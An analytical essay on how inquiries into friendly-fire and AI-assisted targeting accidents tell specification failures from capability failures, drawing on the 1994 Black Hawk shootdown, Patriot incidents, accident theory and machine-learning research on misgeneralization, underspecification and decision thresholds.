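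In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that Maven had helped identify them, according to Airwars. The dead included Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the US military later accepted that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not". According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command said it "did not know" when asked about the use of AI in those strikes. If the command cannot tell which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the civilian toll of those strikes with that of strikes that did not use it.

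Even a reliable comparison of error rates per strike would leave out the effect of speed. If AI support halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but let commanders carry out three times as many strikes, the number hitting the wrong place would rise by half.

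## Why do inquiries into the same kind of accident name different causes?

Investigators name different causes partly because governments set them different questions and give them different evidence, and partly because people disagree about what counts as a cause. Two different accounts of the Minab strike may both be right. The UN mission was looking for violations of law, and it found recklessness. The officials who spoke to reporters about the Pentagon's review described bad intelligence, old imagery and too much faith in software.

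### What each kind of inquiry is for

| Kind of inquiry | Its job | Who reads the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Prevent the next accident | Safety staff who need to know | The inquiry the US Air Force dropped after a 1994 shootdown |
| Accident or command investigation | Establish the facts, often as a basis for discipline or lawsuits | Commanders, lawyers and often the public | USS Vincennes, USS Gettysburg |
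| Board of inquiry | Find underlying causes and draw lessons | The armed forces, with a public summary | Tornado ZG710 |
| Scientific advisory panel | Judge how a whole weapon system performs | The defence secretary, with a public summary | Patriot in Iraq |
| Civil aviation investigation | Prevent the next accident without assigning blame | Other governments and the public | Flight PS752 |

A US Air Force safety board exists only to prevent accidents. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap investigation process*, nobody may use the board's conclusions for discipline or release them to the public, and investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The board's recommendations follow a fixed order of preference, with design changes first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally training and procedures. That order probably makes a board more likely to name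 causes in the equipment. An accident board, by contrast, collects evidence that commanders and lawyers can use, so it has to establish what each person's duties were and who failed to carry them out.

Safety boards keep testimony confidential, so the reports whose witnesses had least to fear stay secret. Much of the public record comes from inquiries in which a frank answer could end a career. A safety board may still lack independence, because the commander who convenes it usually heads the organisation that owned the damaged aircraft. That commander can accept the findings, ask for more work or order a new board to start again.

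British boards of inquiry look for underlying causes that the armed forces can learn from, according to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), who studied friendly fire in the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board had to explain three Patriot incidents and did not have to discipline anyone, so it looked for what the incidents had in common.

Civil aviation investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flying. The annex makes prevention their sole objective and normally puts the country where the crash happened in charge. Iran therefore investigated the loss of PS752, and the annex's focus on prevention rather than blame did little to bring the Iranian military's decisions into the investigation.

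Forces can also investigate themselves badly. *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, found serious flaws in a US Army investigation of a fratricide in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's investigators had cleared its officers without trying to resolve conflicting claims about whether anyone had fired warning shots.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

In the 1994 case, the pilots chose the target themselves, but they relied on IFF and a radar aircraft, and several researchers have since reanalysed the official findings. On 14 April, two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where an international force was protecting Kurdish civilians. The pilots detected two low, slow aircraft and could not identify them electronically. They twice reported the contacts to the radar aircraft, an AWACS, whose crew knew that US Army Black Hawk helicopters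 were in the zone but did not mention them. Each pilot then made one pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. The F-15s shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

A safety investigation began that day, but the US Secretary of Defense ordered an accident board instead because it could disclose more to the public. The board, which had 42 days, blamed a "chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and continued with poor coordination between Army helicopters and Air Force jets and mistakes by the AWACS crew. Finally, the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and the wingman did not say that he had not identified them.

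GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the board's work for Congress and found it extensive but incomplete. The board's report did not discuss the pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS. It also repeated a commander's inaccurate testimony that this officer had no power to stop an engagement.

The board's president also erred in blaming the missing IFF reply on the helicopter pilots, who were using the wrong code, when the evidence left room for an equipment fault. That possibility matters for telling the two kinds of failure apart. A later Air Force analysis indicated that in some sequences the F-15s should have received a reply whatever the code, and it could not explain why they hadn't.

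The lead pilot forgot to switch on his display recorder and did not tell his wingman to switch on the other, so investigators depended on what the pilots told them. Leveson, Allen and Storey point out in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and that their explanations a week after the shootdown differed significantly from their first ones. A safety board might have heard franker testimony.

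Even inside the Air Force, counts of the causes differed. A special task force of more than 120 people named two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew gave the pilots an inaccurate picture, and the pilots misidentified their target. But an official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes.

### Perrow, Snook and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow would look for the cause in the structure of the system. He developed what became normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the theory's two main ideas. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to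 step in. Perrow argued that a system with both will have accidents nobody can foresee or prevent, and that nobody should build such a system if those accidents would be catastrophic.

The Patriot system in 2003 fits Perrow's description quite well, since additional batteries could overload the transponders of friendly aircraft with identification friend-or-foe (IFF) queries, and crews had very little time to decide. On Perrow's view, a failed transponder would be only the trigger, and repairing it would not prevent the next accident.

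Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also loosen the coupling between a system's parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended for returning aircraft would similarly keep a mislabelled jet out of a battery's reach.

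Scott Snook was a US Army officer and organisational researcher who had been a victim of friendly fire. *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book on the Black Hawk shootdown, describes "practical drift", in which people's habits slowly move away from written procedures.

The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters is a good example. One controller was responsible for aircraft heading to the no-fly zone and was supposed to hand them over to another controller when they entered it. In practice the first controller kept the helicopters, probably because they usually stayed near the boundary and two handovers per flight seemed a waste of effort. This worked until 14 April, when the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the edge, and the second did not know they were there.

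Drift makes it hard to judge whether every part worked as specified, because the written procedure is no longer the one in use. The crew failed to do the job the written procedure gave it, but it did what was normal under the procedure crews had been using, apparently without trouble. That procedure was wrong for a flight deep into the zone. An investigator who reads only the manual will find a capability failure in the crew and may miss the specification failure in the procedure that had replaced the written one.

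Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst using her method starts from a constraint, such as "fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft", and asks at each level of the organisation who should have enforced it, what they believed and what information reached them. On this view, an accident can happen even when no part is broken. Leveson and colleagues concluded that all the physical equipment in the Black Hawk case had worked exactly as intended, except perhaps the IFF.

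The radios show what this approach adds. The helicopter pilots' apparent mistake was not changing to the no-fly zone's frequency, though the task force's commander testified that staff had described their use of the other frequency to him as a safety measure. Changing frequency alone would not have let them talk to the F-15s, which had new anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked. A written order told F-15 pilots to switch off the anti-jamming mode when talking to certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. That omission was a specification failure, and it would have cost nothing to correct.

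The helicopters' flight times failed to reach F-15 pilots in much the same way. F-16 pilots had the times because their squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them. The task force's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the times in their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

The two accounts of the Black Hawk shootdown disagree on some points. Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Their argument is stronger, since a terminal that failed that day cannot explain an established habit.

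### The Tornado, level by level

McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, applied her method to ZG710. He started with the aircraft and the battery and worked upwards through battalion headquarters and the RAF wing, then the land and air commands, to the headquarters that ran the war.

The overly broad missile criteria appear at three of these levels. The battery applied them, the battalion did not tell the battery to narrow them, and the top headquarters had no policy requiring anyone to match them to the threats in Iraq. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had identified the same faulty criteria. McCarthy added an account of how many people could have corrected them, which is useful for preventing a repeat.

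McCarthy found a similar gap in the checks on IFF. A ground crew that tests a transponder with the codes it has just loaded can show that the equipment works, but not that the codes are right. He recommended an independent check. He also noted that the land and air commands had exchanged liaison staff, yet the approach route to Ali Al Salem was still planned without accounting for the Patriot batteries.

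The thesis rests mainly on the Ministry of Defence's summary and the Defense Science Board's report, so it could reinterpret their evidence but add little to it. Other reanalyses have the same limit, because a new theory of accidents cannot recover facts that the original investigators left out. Ladkin and Stuphorn's *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, for example, started from the accident board's executive summary.

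### Is it too easy to find a specification failure?

Leveson writes that "most accidents involving software are due to errors in the software requirements". If so, specification failures should account for most of the accidents in any list of those involving automated weapons. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, warn that hindsight leads investigators to blame requirements too often. After an accident, an investigator can always name a requirement that would have prevented it, and may then assume that somebody was at fault for not writing it.

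The statistics also depend on how researchers sort the cases. One study of more than 1,000 bug reports attributed 24% to requirements, while an earlier study of more than 16,000 attributed 8%. Johnson and Holloway doubt that the requirements were so much better written in the larger study's projects. The smaller study used nine broad categories, while the larger used several dozen, so fewer of its cases fell under "requirements" by default.

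Their main example is an airliner whose engine shut down soon after take-off when both channels of its electronic controller failed. In one channel, the way the software filled unused memory had made an error more likely, which looks like a faulty requirement. But the other channel had probably failed because of cracked solder joints, and both channels used the same kind of resistor pack. An investigator who stopped at the requirement would have fixed the software but not the solder joints.

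The warning about hindsight applies to Patriot too, because it is easy to call criteria too broad once they have matched a Tornado. But the RAF's Board also compared the criteria with the known threat from Iraq, which planners could have done before the war.

### If the system is at fault, who is responsible?

The main objection to systems accounts is that they spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held responsible. Joan Piper, whose daughter Laura died in one of the Black Hawks, titled her book *Chain of Events*, after the accident board's phrase, and put "The Government Cover-Up" in the subtitle. Military authorities investigated 14 officers. They court-martialled one, who was acquitted, and gave ten others reprimands or milder letters.

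GAO gathered evidence that supports the families' complaint about the pilots. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction from the Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept. The accident board never learned that the director of air operations had then repeated the order to report to that officer. Officials also told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots to hurry and that the helicopters had posed no threat. One suggested that rivalry with the F-16 pilots may have made them rush.

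Blaming the operator often leaves the danger in place. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from Leveson's work. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died while coupling trains, and managers blamed the deaths on worker error. Individual carelessness doesn't explain more than six deaths a day well. Eventually the law banned coupling by hand. Leveson argues that the best accident models "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved.

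A systems account can hold more people answerable without excusing anyone. Leveson and her co-authors list the F-15 pilots' indiscipline among the causes of the shootdown, and add that commanders had known of enough close calls to hold a safety meeting about them a week before it. In practice, though, punishment tends to be lighter higher up the chain of command. The pilots received reprimands and later a three-year ban from flying duties, while the task force's commander received a milder letter and lost his command.

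McCarthy lists "Blame is the enemy of safety" among the assumptions of Leveson's approach. This assumption goes too far for armed forces, because an order to report before firing protects nobody if pilots can ignore it without consequence. Armed forces would do better to run two inquiries, one with protected testimony to find causes and another to decide on discipline. The US Air Force's rules allow this, but in 1994 the accident board replaced the safety investigation.

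### Naming a cause in the first week

The day after the three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Rumours pointed to a ground-based missile system, but by 4 March The Wall Street Journal had reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three.

*A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine, 2026), published a day later, mentions the Journal's report but says the general consensus pointed to a Patriot, and asks why Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile. If a fighter pilot fired, that question is irrelevant, and investigators would need to know what the pilot saw, whether IFF worked and who was directing the fighter, much as they did in 1994.

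The physical evidence gives the Journal's version some support. TWZ noted that one F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and that everyone survived. These details fit small missiles fired from behind better than large ones fired from the ground, although TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report. CENTCOM's wording could cover either version, because a fighter hunting drones over its own country is part of that country's air defences.

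Neither government appears to have published a finding. On 7 December, *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and mentioned no result from the investigation. People may have suspected Patriot simply because it had shot down friendly jets before, much as the press wrongly suspected software at Lohatla.

The US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and rescuers recovered the pilot. Two days later, Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, reported Central Command's preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and US forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, noted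 that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. An American official told AP that US forces had fired on it. A full investigation continues, and nobody has said publicly whether a sensor, a rule or a person was at fault.

On the day of the assessment, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" in official terminology. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026) quotes his reason: "There is nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire."

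His complaint about the old term is fair, but "friendly fire" at least identifies the victim and leaves the cause open. "Incorrect targeting" attributes the error to targeting before anyone has investigated. It would describe ZG710 poorly, because the attackers followed their rules and the aircraft's transponder had failed. It also omits whom the weapon hit, so it would apply equally to the school in Minab and the F-16.

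## Can the two kinds of failure still be told apart when the system has learned from data?

Investigators can often still separate the two kinds of failure, but they have to experiment on the system instead of reading its rules. The RAF's Board of Inquiry could compare the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile with the known threat from Iraq and conclude that the criteria were too broad. Nobody writes criteria such as "below 1,500 metres" for a learned classifier. Instead, training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs match the labels on a set of examples.

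In a hypothetical case, an air force replaces the written criteria in a missile battery with a neural network. Developers train it on 20,000 recorded tracks, half of them missiles and half friendly aircraft. Each record gives the object's speed, height, course and rate of descent, and whether it answered an IFF query. The friendly tracks come from exercises in which ground crews had checked every transponder, so every friendly aircraft answered. None of the missiles answered. The network makes no mistakes on tracks that the developers held back for testing. In its first week of service, a friendly jet with a dead transponder dives towards its airfield. The network labels the jet a missile, and the battery shoots it down.

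No part of the battery malfunctioned, and nobody had explicitly instructed it to fire on silent aircraft. Five choices together made up its specification, and the developers probably did not think of most of them as instructions.

| Choice | What it settles | In this battery |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Which answer counts as right | "Missile" or "friendly", all correct |
| Training data | Which situations the examples cover | No friendly aircraft with a silent transponder |
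| Objective | How training scores an error | Every wrong label counts the same |
| Firing threshold | How probable a missile must be before the battery fires | More than 50% |
| Operating envelope | Where commanders may use the network | Anywhere with friendly aircraft |

### Could the inputs separate a friend from a missile?

If a silent jet and a missile can produce identical records, no classifier can distinguish them, however many examples it learns from. The shootdown would then be a capability failure, and the remedy would be a better radar, another sensor or a longer look at the track. The Board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 once the jet's flight path changed, so the information that could have saved it may have become available only after the launch.

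Investigators can test this by training a copy of the network briefly on a few hundred tracks of silent friendly aircraft, then trying it on other such tracks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar test as a provisional definition of capability, under which a model is capable of a task if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a model from scratch. If a few hundred tracks are enough, the network could already extract what it needed from the flight data, and the shootdown did not result from a lack of ability.

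A failed test is harder to interpret, because the records may lack the necessary information or the network may be too small to use it. Testing a larger network or an experienced operator on the same records could help show which. If either can separate the tracks, the sensors were good enough.

### Would more of the same data help?

A network that errs because it has seen too few examples should improve with more of them. Here, another million tracks from the same exercises would make no difference, because the rule "silent means missile" would be right about every one. The error comes from what the developers chose to record, so this is a specification failure.

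The network has also misgeneralised. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

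Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. They rewarded it for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they call a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner competently and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by standing still.

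An accident inquiry needs a broader view of specification than that of Shah and colleagues, who would call the agent's specification correct because its rewards were correct throughout. The developers of the battery's network chose the recordings as well as the labels, and the recordings left open what to do about a silent friend. Langosco and colleagues describe more varied training as a way to specify what an agent should do in unfamiliar conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a system can have a badly specified goal and also misgeneralise, so finding one fault does not exclude the other.

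Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions to earn rewards. They warn that the two failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. The battery's network learned this way and has no goal in the sense that the CoinRun agent does. Investigators can still find out which rule the network relies on by changing one input at a time.

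Ordinary training may neglect exceptions even when the training data include them. If silent friends made up one track in 10,000, a network could get all of them wrong and lose only 0.01% of its score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an alternative that concentrates training on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The paper proves that agents resist misgeneralisation when their training comes close to minimising the largest shortfall. In its experiments, agents trained with existing versions of the method misgeneralised less than agents trained the ordinary way, but still did so sometimes. The approach helps only if the recordings contain silent friends or the simulator can generate them.

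Developers may also become able to predict misgeneralisation from how a system was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways, tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and developed a prediction method that fitted the results well. If a similar method worked for radar classifiers, developers could look for the silent-friend rule before the battery entered service.

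### Vehicle recognition without the vehicle

Radar classifiers already learn rules of this kind. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studied networks that identify vehicles in radar images of the ground. On MSTAR, a standard set of images of ten military vehicles, a modern network gets about 99% right. Shaya blanked out the central part of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network on the remaining border. It still got 73.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. The network could evidently identify most vehicles from the ground around them.

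A newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle had the same problem. With the vehicle removed, a network still scored 63.3% on images from familiar scenes, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In unfamiliar scenes, a network trained on whole images scored only 22.8%, while one trained on the vehicle alone scored 30.8%, so including the background in training lowered accuracy there. Training on more radar images did not solve this either. A model that had first learned from about 180,000 of them relied on the background even more.

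A developer who tested only on familiar scenes would have seen a score above 90% and no sign of trouble. The battery's developers made the same mistake when they tested the network on more tracks from the same exercises.

### Networks with the same score

A system may also learn the wrong rule by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it produces can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights.

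They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the highest-scoring model has to use the misleading clue. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks improved its score, but they would be missing wherever the network had to make the diagnosis itself. Suppose that flight path alone identifies 99% of the battery's recorded tracks and IFF identifies all of them. Training for accuracy then pushes every network towards IFF, and the failure is structural. If both identify every track, the data don't determine which one a network will use.

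Retraining can show whether chance played a part in the failure. Investigators could train ten copies of the network with different random seeds, delete the IFF reply from 1,000 recorded friendly tracks, and run the altered tracks through each copy. If all ten copies label nearly every track a missile, the developers need new data. If only four do, chance played a part, and the developers could have found a safer network among the other six by running this test before delivery. Either way, the original specification did not settle how to treat a friendly track with no IFF reply.

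Changing the random seed used in training can change a model's error rate substantially. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers trained a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

Agreement, however, is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed necessary details from programming tasks and asked language models to solve each one ten times. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the tasks. In those cases the model used the same reading of an ambiguous instruction every time, so its answers did not reveal the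 ambiguity. If all ten copies of the battery's network agree, investigators still have to check whether anyone specified the answer.

### Do the labels and costs match what commanders want?

The labels in the battery's data were correct, but developers often have to use a substitute for what they want to predict. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that US healthcare providers used to find the patients who most needed care. Its developers used past healthcare spending to represent medical need. Black patients spend less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, even though it may have predicted spending very well. A missile classifier would have a similar flaw if its labels came from the old software's classifications, because it would learn the old mistakes and score highly for repeating them.

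The costs of errors are easier to overlook because developers can leave them out. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a track is a missile, C_false the cost of firing on a friend, and C_miss the cost of letting a missile through, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice only if

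p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a commander considers a missed missile ten times as bad as a lost aircraft, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use 50%. A developer who never asks how bad each error is has therefore specified that they are equally bad. This is probably common, because accuracy is the usual measure of success. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports a survey of 2,610 papers from three major conferences, in which accuracy was the dominant measure outside healthcare.

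The probability also depends on how common missiles are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a track is a missile equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often missiles produce the observed evidence than friendly aircraft do. At the Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, the prior odds are 1 to 4,000. If shooting at a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are equally bad, firing makes sense only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 4,000. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad, the likelihood ratio must exceed 400.

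Few predictive tools come close to such ratios. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) puts the likelihood ratio of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, at about 4.3 for predicting violent re-arrest. Missile tracks are easier to classify than people, and a battery can combine several clues. If every missile is silent and one friendly flight in 200 is, silence alone multiplies the odds of a missile by 200. The flight path then has to multiply them by more than 20 to exceed 4,000, provided that transponder faults are unrelated to how an aircraft flies. The battery's network had no silent friendly aircraft in its training data, so it could treat silence as conclusive.

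### A wrong ratio that looks like poor accuracy

Suppose the developers correct their data by adding friendly flights with silent transponders, at the real rate of transponder failure. The new network flags 99% of missiles and one friendly flight in 1,000. But half of the training tracks are still missiles. As *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains, the mix of classes in the training data sets a trained classifier's starting odds. This network's starting odds are therefore one friend per missile, and the battery fires whenever the network's output exceeds 50%.

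| | Test set | War | War, corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Friendly flights | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Missiles flagged | 9,900 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Friends flagged | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Share of flags that are missiles | 99.9% | 20% | 96% |

This network's error rates for missiles and for friends are the same as in testing, though to a commander it seems to have collapsed and the obvious response is to demand a more accurate one. Only the mix of missiles and friends has changed, and the developers specified the wrong mix. This is the same base-rate effect that made 18% of Patriot's engagements fratricides in 2003.

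The correction requires no retraining. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one mix to another, which amounts to multiplying the odds by the change in the ratio. When this network gives a track a 99.9% probability of being a missile, the odds are 999 to 1. Dividing by 4,000 gives odds of about 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the battery should fire only if the uncorrected output exceeds 4,000/4,001, or 99.975%. The last column of the table assumes that at this threshold the network flags 90% of missiles and one friendly flight in 100,000.

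Investigators can distinguish a wrong ratio from poor accuracy by calculating separate error rates for missiles and friendly aircraft. If both rates match the tests, the assumed ratio or the threshold was wrong, which is a specification failure. If the rates are worse than in the tests, either the tracks have changed or the sensors are failing. If no threshold lets the battery stop most missiles without hitting too many friendly aircraft, the network or its sensors are not good enough, which is a capability failure.

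The correction assumes that missiles and friends each look as they did in training and that only their proportions differ. That assumption fails for the original network because its training data included no silent friends. If the network gives a silent jet odds of a million to one in favour of a missile, dividing by 4,000 still leaves 250 to one, and the battery fires. The correction also preserves any error in the network's own odds. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size, so odds that were ten times too high remain ten times too high.

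Developers can also account for the severity of each kind of error by changing the training mix. Under Elkan's formula, getting a 90% threshold from a method that uses 50% takes nine times as many friendly examples. An investigator who finds nine friendly tracks per missile in the data cannot tell whether the developers expected nine friends per missile or considered a fratricide nine times as bad as a miss. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the severity figures afterwards, which also leaves those figures where an inquiry can read them.

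### Was the silent jet inside the envelope?

Suppose the developers had limited the network to airspace where every friendly aircraft answers IFF. If a commander then used it in a war where transponders fail, the failure would lie in the decision to deploy it. The commander would have used it outside the conditions it was meant for, much as the Army did with the Patriots it left running for days in 1991.

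In the invented case, the stated envelope covered all friendly aircraft, so the developers had promised that the network could handle silent jets. It could not, which was a capability failure by the standard of that promise. But the network did what it was trained to do, so if the training data is the standard, the specification was at fault. Both descriptions are useful, because the commander needs a network that meets the requirement and the developers need to know that it fell short because of their recordings.

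Shaya's experiments show how accuracy can fall at the edge of an envelope. A network trained on images from one set of radar angles and tested at another got, on average over many combinations, 57% right when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. With the total number of images fixed, accuracy depended on how close the nearest training angle was, and training on more angles did not help.

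The network was less accurate when the gap affected only some types of vehicle. In one test with a gap of 45 degrees, when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, the network identified 22.4% of images correctly. When Shaya supplied such images for 30 of the 40 types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30. It had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from that angle must be one of those 30 types. The battery's network made the same kind of error when it classified a silent object as a missile, since the only silent objects in its training data were missiles.

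The network's answers did not show that these cases were unfamiliar. But a radar's operators know the angle from which it took an image. Shaya suggests measuring how far that angle is from the nearest training example for each possible vehicle, and sending the image to a human analyst if the difference is large. Developers could likewise prevent a battery from firing automatically on any silent track, because they know the training data included no silent friendly tracks.

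### Systematic and erratic mistakes

Repeating a decision can give further evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For the battery, suppose investigators replay the silent jet's track 100 times with small random changes in the radar noise, and score each launch as 1 and each decision to hold fire as 0. If the network fires 95 times, its error is 0.95, of which 0.9025 is bias squared and 0.0475 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 5%. If it fires 10 times, its error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 90%.

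The two networks need different repairs. A majority vote over nine independent replays would cut the second network's wrong launches from one in ten to about one in 1,000. The same vote would make the first network fire on the friendly jet almost every time. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged a language model's answers to science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change.

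Their main experiments tested language models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Within one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

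That conclusion does not show that specification failures will become rare. The researchers believed that the objectives in their tasks had no significant errors, so the experiments were unlikely to find any. They split bias into a part that comes from departing from the training objective and a part that comes from the objective being wrong. They expect the first part and the variance to shrink as models improve, which would leave the objective as the main source of error wherever it is wrong.

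Capability failures can produce systematic errors as well as erratic ones, so the pattern of errors is a poor guide to whether a failure was one of specification or capability. The Patriot clock at Dhahran drifted in the same direction every time, and the misaligned launcher in Tehran was wrong by the same angle for every target, yet both were capability failures. Investigators can replay a track to find out whether a mistake will recur, but they still need to test the sensors, the data and the threshold to find out why.

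### Is the distinction still worth making?

The main argument for keeping the distinction is that fixing the wrong kind of failure can make a weapon more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and judging how good they are. Better predictions would normally reduce its failures, but if its judgement of what is good is biased, they make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the battery, a more reliable radar and a faster launcher would help the original network shoot down friendly aircraft that send no signal.

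Asking about capability also keeps an inquiry from overlooking whether the system works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize scholars and policymakers for debating whether AI systems have the right values before establishing whether the systems work at all. An inquiry that went straight to the harms of fratricide could likewise fail to notice that a radar cannot measure height.

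Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, also criticize explanations that stop at the technology. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Press reports focused on the software, which had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, but the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review how the cars' operators behaved but rarely did, and the operator that night had been looking at a phone. The cars were on the road for testing, so everyone involved expected the software to make mistakes. On this view, the inquiry should focus on the fact that nobody had prepared for those mistakes, not on whether the software had the wrong instructions or carried them out badly.

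Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses Leveson's theory to argue that safety is a property of the whole system, and that a reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Flying can be safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Likewise, a network whose flags are wrong four times out of five could be tolerable in the battery if each flag only prompted a call to headquarters and there was time to make it.

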